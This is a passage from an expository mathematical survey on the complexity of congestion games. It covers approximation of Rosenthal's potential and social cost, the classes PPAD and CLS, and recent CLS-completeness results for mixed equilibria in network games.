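A minimum of Rosenthal's potential is an equilibrium with a guarantee on its social cost, which is at most twice the optimum for linear costs. Bilò and colleagues studied how hard it is to find one when the game lists each player's strategies. If costs never fall with load, the difficulty depends on how many resources a strategy can contain:

- with one resource, the problem is polynomial;
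- with two, it is polynomial if all players have the same strategies and NP-hard otherwise;
- with three or more, it is NP-hard even if all players have the same strategies.

If costs never rise with load, the problem can be NP-hard even when each player chooses between two resources and all resources have the same cost function. For games in which each player uses one resource, Bilò and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a state whose potential is at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times the lowest possible. This factor grows like the logarithm of the number of players $n$, and they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better one unless P = NP.

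When costs are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, a fast algorithm can find a profile whose potential is within a constant factor of the minimum, where the constant depends on the degree. For linear costs this factor is 1.5, and no fast algorithm can achieve a smaller one unless P = NP. Improvement steps from the resulting profile can only lower the potential further, but they may take a long time to reach an equilibrium.

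For linear costs, this approach does not improve the guarantee on social cost. The potential can be as low as half the social cost, so a profile with 1.5 times the lowest potential can cost up to three times the optimum, while any equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum.

### Fast approximation and the price of anarchy

A planner can do better by approximating the social cost directly. Bilò and colleagues build on an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing that, for polynomial costs of degree at most $d$, comes within a factor of $B_{d+1}$ of the optimal social cost. The *Bell number* $B_k$ is the number of ways to divide $k$ objects into groups. For example, $B_3 = 5$ because three objects can form one group, three separate groups, or a pair and a single object in three ways. Guaranteeing a factor smaller than $B_{d+1}$ is NP-hard.

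The table compares these factors with the price of anarchy for players of equal weight.

| Maximum degree | Best polynomial-time factor for social cost | Best polynomial-time factor for the potential | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.84 | between 8 and 9.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 6.75 | between 16 and 47.8 |
| 4 | 52 | 19.54 | between 243 and 277 |

At every degree in the table, a planner with a fast algorithm can guarantee a lower social cost than the worst equilibrium may have. The resulting profile need not be an equilibrium, so players might not follow it voluntarily. Paccagnan and Gairing's algorithm addresses this by taxing the resources, which changes the players' incentives.

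The Bell numbers also limit what any local search is likely to achieve. Suppose some kind of equilibrium always cost less than $B_{d+1}$ times the optimum by a fixed margin, and finding one were a problem in PLS. Finding one would solve the NP-hard approximation problem, so a problem in PLS would be NP-hard and NP would equal coNP. For linear costs, a stricter kind of equilibrium is therefore unlikely to lower the worst-case ratio from 2.5 to below 2 if local search can still find it. Perfect equilibria are one stricter kind, and Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues proved that their price of anarchy is still $d^{\Omega(d)}$, meaning it grows at least as fast as $d$ raised to a power proportional to $d$.

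## The difficulty of computing a mixed equilibrium

When players share the same cost functions, every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is never harder than finding a pure one, and it can be much easier. In the cut game, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, but all players tossing a fair coin to choose left or right is a mixed equilibrium, which takes no search to find. Each neighbor is equally likely to be on either side, so a player has the same expected cost on both. In the example with edge weights 3, 2 and 1, player 1's expected cost is 7.5 on either side.

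The hardness of finding pure equilibria therefore does not carry over to mixed ones. Researchers have since proved that mixed equilibria are also hard to find, but in a different sense, involving the classes PPAD and CLS.

### PPAD and the end of a line

PPAD contains search problems whose solutions exist because of a fixed-point argument like the one in Nash's proof. Papadimitriou introduced the class in 1994 and defined it through the problem End-of-Line. An instance describes a directed graph with $2^n$ vertices, each with at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices. Given one vertex where a path starts, the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. Such a vertex exists because the path from the given vertex cannot revisit a vertex and must therefore end.

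The instance describes the graph with two logical circuits instead of listing it. One circuit computes the next vertex on a path and the other computes the previous vertex. With $n = 100$, the graph has more than $10^{30}$ vertices, so following the path could take far too long. A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-Line, and it is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it.

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a game given as a table of payoffs is PPAD-complete. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes how researchers proved this for four players, then three and finally two.

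### CLS and gradient descent

Some problems lie in both PPAD and PLS. For these, Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS, for "continuous local search", in 2011. Its defining problem has a function $p$ that assigns a height between 0 and 1 to every point of a cube, and a function $g$ that maps each point of the cube to another. Both functions are continuous, with a stated limit on how fast they can change. The task is to find a point $x$ with

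$$p(g(x)) \ge p(x) - \varepsilon,$$

which means that moving from $x$ to $g(x)$ lowers the height by at most $\varepsilon$.

Two arguments show that a solution exists. First, applying $g$ repeatedly lowers the height by more than $\varepsilon$ each time until it reaches a solution, which must happen within about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. This is a local search, so the problem is in PLS. Second, $g$ has a fixed point, and any point that $g$ barely moves is a solution because the height barely changes there. The problem is therefore in PPAD. Neither argument gives a fast algorithm, because $\varepsilon$ can be tiny, such as $10^{-100}$.

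Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that CLS is smaller than the set of all problems in both PPAD and PLS. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, disproved this by showing that

$$\text{CLS} = \text{PPAD} \cap \text{PLS}.$$

Until then, the only known complete problems for the intersection were artificial. One of them provides an instance of End-of-Line and an unrelated instance of a PLS-complete problem, and asks for a solution to either. Fearnley and colleagues reduced this problem to gradient descent on a square. Gradient descent repeatedly moves in the direction in which a function falls fastest. It stops at a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero or only the boundary prevents further descent. (The technical name is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point.)

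The proof draws the paths of the End-of-Line instance on the square. The function falls along edges that lead to a higher-numbered vertex and rises along edges that lead to a lower-numbered one. The ends of the paths become stationary points, but unwanted ones also appear where a falling edge meets a rising one. At each of these, the proof builds a labyrinth from the PLS instance, so that finding the stationary point inside it means solving that instance. Every stationary point therefore gives a solution to one of the two problems.

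### Mixed equilibria as stationary points

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a game with common costs is in CLS. It is in PLS because a pure equilibrium is a valid answer, and in PPAD by Nash's fixed-point argument. Rosenthal's potential gives a single argument for both. If a player shifts some probability from one strategy to another, the expected potential changes by that probability times the difference between the strategies' expected costs. The mixed equilibria are therefore exactly the stationary points of the expected potential.

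Take two drivers who choose between identical roads with cost $c(x) = x$. The potential is 3 if they choose the same road and 2 if they do not. If they take the first road with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected potential is

$$2 + pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 3 - p - q + 2pq.$$

Its slope is $2q - 1$ in $p$ and $2p - 1$ in $q$. The stationary points are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the drivers take different roads, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where each driver chooses either road with equal probability.

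A problem in both PPAD and PLS cannot be complete for either class unless one contains the other, which most researchers doubt. CLS-completeness is therefore the strongest result of this kind one could expect for mixed equilibria.

### Games that list their strategies

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete when the input lists every player's strategies. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can lower their expected cost by more than $\varepsilon$, which is also given in the input.

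The problem is hard only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Suppose the cost of every resource is between 0 and 1. With $n$ players and $m$ resources, Rosenthal's potential is at most $nm$, so players who switch only when it lowers their cost by more than $\varepsilon$ must stop within $nm/\varepsilon$ steps. With 30 players and 40 resources, this bound is 120,000 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $1.2 \times 10^{33}$ steps for $\varepsilon = 10^{-30}$.

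Babichenko and Rubinstein start from gradient descent on a square and build a game whose equilibria give a stationary point of the function. In the simplest version, one team chooses a point $x$ and another chooses a point $y$. All players mainly want the two points to be close together, and care much less about improving the function's value at $x$. Because they want to match the other team, players don't spread their probabilities over distant points. If they settle near a point that is not stationary, one of them can gain by moving slightly.

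The players in this version have infinitely many choices, so the actual construction writes each coordinate in binary and assigns one player to each digit. Moving from 0111 to the next number, 1000, would then require four players to switch at once, but none of them gains by switching alone. An additional player, who can override any number of final digits, makes the move possible with a single switch. Further players carry out the steps of evaluating the function.

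Each player's payoff in this game is a sum of terms. Each term depends on the actions of at most five players, who all receive the same amount from it. Babichenko and Rubinstein turn this game into a congestion game with the kind of resources that represent any coordination game, using one resource for every group of five players and every combination of their actions. With $n$ players and at most $m$ actions each, there are at most $n^5m^5$ resources, which is polynomial.

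This proof does not cover network games because the players' sets of resources need not be paths in a common network. Every game with an exact potential can be represented on some network, but a reduction also has to keep that network small. In their paper on gradient descent, Fearnley and colleagues named network games as the natural next case.

### Removing the squares

Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan settled that case in September 2026 by proving that finding a mixed equilibrium of a network game is CLS-complete, even when every road's cost is proportional to its load.

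Their proof starts from a result of Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), who showed in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* that finding a stationary point of a quadratic polynomial is CLS-complete when each variable lies between 0 and 1. They use squared terms to encode a calculation in the variables. For example, minimizing $(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)^2$ forces $x_3$ to equal $x_1 + x_2$ where possible.

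The expected potential of a game has no such squares, because each player uses only one strategy at a time. When costs are linear, it is *bilinear*, meaning it contains only constants, single variables and products of two different variables. A bilinear function is linear in each variable separately, so it has a minimum at which every variable is 0 or 1. A quadratic may have no stationary point of this kind. For example, the only stationary point of $\tfrac12 z^2 - \tfrac13 z$ is $z = \tfrac13$.

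One might try to remove the square by making two copies of $z$, called $x$ and $y$, and replacing $z^2$ with $xy$. Applied to twice the function above, this gives

$$xy - \tfrac13(x+y).$$

The point $x = y = \tfrac13$ is stationary, as it should be, but so is $x = 1$, $y = 0$. There the function would fall if $x$ rose above 1 or $y$ fell below 0, but the constraints rule out both changes. The copies differ at this second point, and it gives no indication of the answer $\tfrac13$.

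### Two ways to decode a solution

A bilinear function always has stationary points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so no construction can exclude them. Anagnostides and colleagues instead ensure that these points solve the original problem in a different way.

Let $p$ be the original quadratic, scaled so that its second derivative in each variable is at most 1 in absolute value. We place a grid with spacing $\delta$ over its domain and look for a grid point where moving a single variable to a neighboring value never lowers $p$. At such a point, the slope of $p$ in any variable is at least $-\delta/2$ if the variable can rise and at most $\delta/2$ if it can fall. If $\delta$ is small enough, we can round the point to an exact stationary point in polynomial time.

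This grid search is a problem in PLS, so it reduces to finding a locally maximal cut. If a bit $b_q$ records which side of the cut each vertex $q$ is on, the negative of the cut's weight is a bilinear function $h$ of the bits, with integer coefficients. Every local minimum of $h$ can be converted into a stationary point of $p$.

The combined function $\Phi$ contains $h$ and, for every bit, two copies $x$ and $y$ of all the variables of $p$. Each bit also has two *control variables*, $s$ and $s'$, whose average stands for the bit. Let $z$ be the average of the copies, $d_i = x_i - y_i$ their disagreement in variable $i$, $F_i$ the slope of $p$ in that variable, and $Q_{ii}$ its second derivative. Anagnostides and colleagues choose the terms of $\Phi$ so that its slopes for each bit are

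$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s} = \frac{R}{2} + \frac{s-s'}{16}, \qquad \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s'} = \frac{R}{2} - \frac{s-s'}{16},$$

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\tau^2}{4}\Big(F_i(z) + \big(1 - \tfrac{Q_{ii}}{2}\big)d_i\Big) - \tau R, \qquad \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial y_i} = \frac{\tau^2}{4}\Big(F_i(z) - \big(1 - \tfrac{Q_{ii}}{2}\big)d_i\Big) + \tau R,$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive constant. The same quantity $R$ appears in all four slopes, and it is close to the slope of $h$ in that bit.

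At a stationary point, the two controls of a bit are equal. If $s$ were larger than $s'$, then $s$ could fall and $s'$ could rise, so the slope in $s$ would be at most zero and the slope in $s'$ at least zero. But the slope in $s$ would exceed the slope in $s'$ by $(s-s')/8$, a contradiction.

If some bit's controls are strictly between 0 and 1, their slopes must be zero, so $R = 0$. The slopes in $x_i$ and $y_i$ then have the same form as those of the controls, and the same argument shows that the copies agree. Both slopes therefore equal $\tfrac14\tau^2F_i(z)$, so $z$ is a stationary point of $p$.

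Otherwise, all the controls are 0 or 1. If a bit is 0, its $R$ cannot be negative, and if it is 1, its $R$ cannot be positive. The slope of $h$ in that bit is a whole number that differs from $R$ by at most 9/16, so it cannot have the opposite sign. Flipping any single bit therefore does not lower $h$, so the bits form a local minimum of $h$, which leads to a stationary point of $p$ through the grid.

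### From a bilinear function to a road network

$\Phi$ becomes a game if each variable is the probability that one player chooses action 1 instead of action 0. A term $w\,v_iv_j$ becomes a cost of $w$ to each of players $i$ and $j$ when both choose action 1, and an extra player accounts for the terms with a single variable. The slope of $\Phi$ in a variable is then that player's extra expected cost of choosing action 1, so the equilibria of the game are stationary points of $\Phi$. This is a *network coordination game*, in which linked pairs of players have identical payoffs from each interaction. The complexity of finding an equilibrium in these games had also been open since 2011. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues had already shown that finding a perfect equilibrium of these games is in CLS, so that problem is now known to be CLS-complete as well.

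The last step adapts a road grid that Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking designed in 2008 for pure equilibria. For $N$ players with two actions each, the grid has $2N$ rows and $2N$ columns, with one row and one column per action. A driver who chooses action $r$ enters at row $r$, follows it to the diagonal and then turns down column $r$ to the exit. The routes of two different drivers cross exactly once, where one is on its row and the other is on its column. A shared road at the crossing costs each driver $w$ times its load, which is $w$ for a driver alone and $2w$ if both use it. The additional $w$ reproduces the interaction between their actions, and fixed costs at the entrances offset the cost to each driver when alone.

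Drivers could also turn at other places in the grid. Row roads cost more toward the bottom, and the entrance and exit costs are balanced so that any unintended route costs more than an intended one, whatever the other drivers do. So no driver uses an unintended route at equilibrium, even with a small probability.

To make these fixed costs proportional to load, Anagnostides and colleagues add $16N^3$ drivers with no other route to each row road. For $N = 2$, each row road gets 128 such drivers, and a road that should cost 129 gets the cost function $c(x) = x$. An original player who uses it alone brings the load to 129 and so has a cost of 129. A second original player would raise the cost only to 130.

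The hardness depends on costs of very different sizes. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, point out that a bilinear function with small whole-number coefficients is easy to handle, because one can start with all variables at 0 or 1 and flip them one at a time, and every improving flip lowers the function by at least 1. But they prove that the quadratic problem remains CLS-complete with small coefficients. A term such as $(2u - v)^2$ pulls $u$ toward half of $v$, so a chain of such terms can produce extremely small values without large coefficients.

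### Player-specific costs

With player-specific costs, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning that every problem in PPAD reduces to it. This follows because the problem is already PPAD-hard for ordinary two-player games, and the encoding turns any such game into a congestion game with one resource for each cell of the payoff table. If each player has $m$ actions, the congestion game has $m^2$ resources and each strategy contains $m$ of them.

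Every profile has the same costs as in the original game, so any mixed strategies have the same expected costs and the two games have the same mixed equilibria. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding a mixed equilibrium in congestion games with player-specific costs would therefore also find one in any two-player game, and every problem in PPAD could then be solved in polynomial time. The grid of streets and avenues extends the result to road networks with only two drivers.

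With common costs, a two-player game is easy to solve if each player's $m$ strategies are listed explicitly, because an algorithm can check all $m^2$ profiles for a pure equilibrium. With player-specific costs, finding a mixed equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. The problem is in PPAD because one can write the game as a two-player payoff table of polynomial size, and it is not in CLS unless PPAD is contained in PLS. The hardness requires strategies with several resources. In singleton and matroid games whose costs never fall with load, adding players or resources one at a time quickly finds a pure equilibrium, which is also a mixed one.

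Player-specific costs have a similar effect when companies divide their traffic among several routes. According to *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023), Klimm and Warode proved in 2020 that finding an equilibrium in this setting is PPAD-complete when the costs are linear.

### What completeness implies about running time

None of these results rules out a fast algorithm, since P might equal NP. CLS-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding mixed equilibria of network games would yield one for every problem in CLS. As Fearnley and colleagues explain, given any problem in PPAD and any problem in PLS, such an algorithm would let us quickly solve at least one of the two, but not choose which.

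Cryptography gives further reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. In their paper on quadratic programs, Fearnley and colleagues list several assumptions that would make CLS hard, including the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) connects cryptography to one problem in CLS, finding a fixed point of a function whose output never falls when its input rises. A fast algorithm for mixed equilibria of network games would also solve this problem.

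Completeness also concerns only the hardest instances and does not determine how long they take. A reduction may turn a small instance into a much larger one, so even if End-of-Line needed exponential time, a problem it reduces to might need much less. Estimates of running time therefore require stronger assumptions. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses the hypothesis that End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the circuits' description and the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by logarithmic factors. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT does not refute this hypothesis, because although End-of-Line can be written as a 3-SAT formula of similar size, the running time that Brunner and colleagues give improves the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor.

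Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under this hypothesis, even a rough approximation of an equilibrium is hard to compute in two-player games. If each player has $m$ actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is a constant $\gamma$ such that no algorithm finds an equilibrium to within $\gamma$ in time $m^{(\log m)^{1-\xi}}$, for any fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in $m$. Because the encoding preserves all costs, the bound also applies to two-player congestion games with player-specific costs. With common costs, improvement steps reach that level of accuracy in polynomial time.
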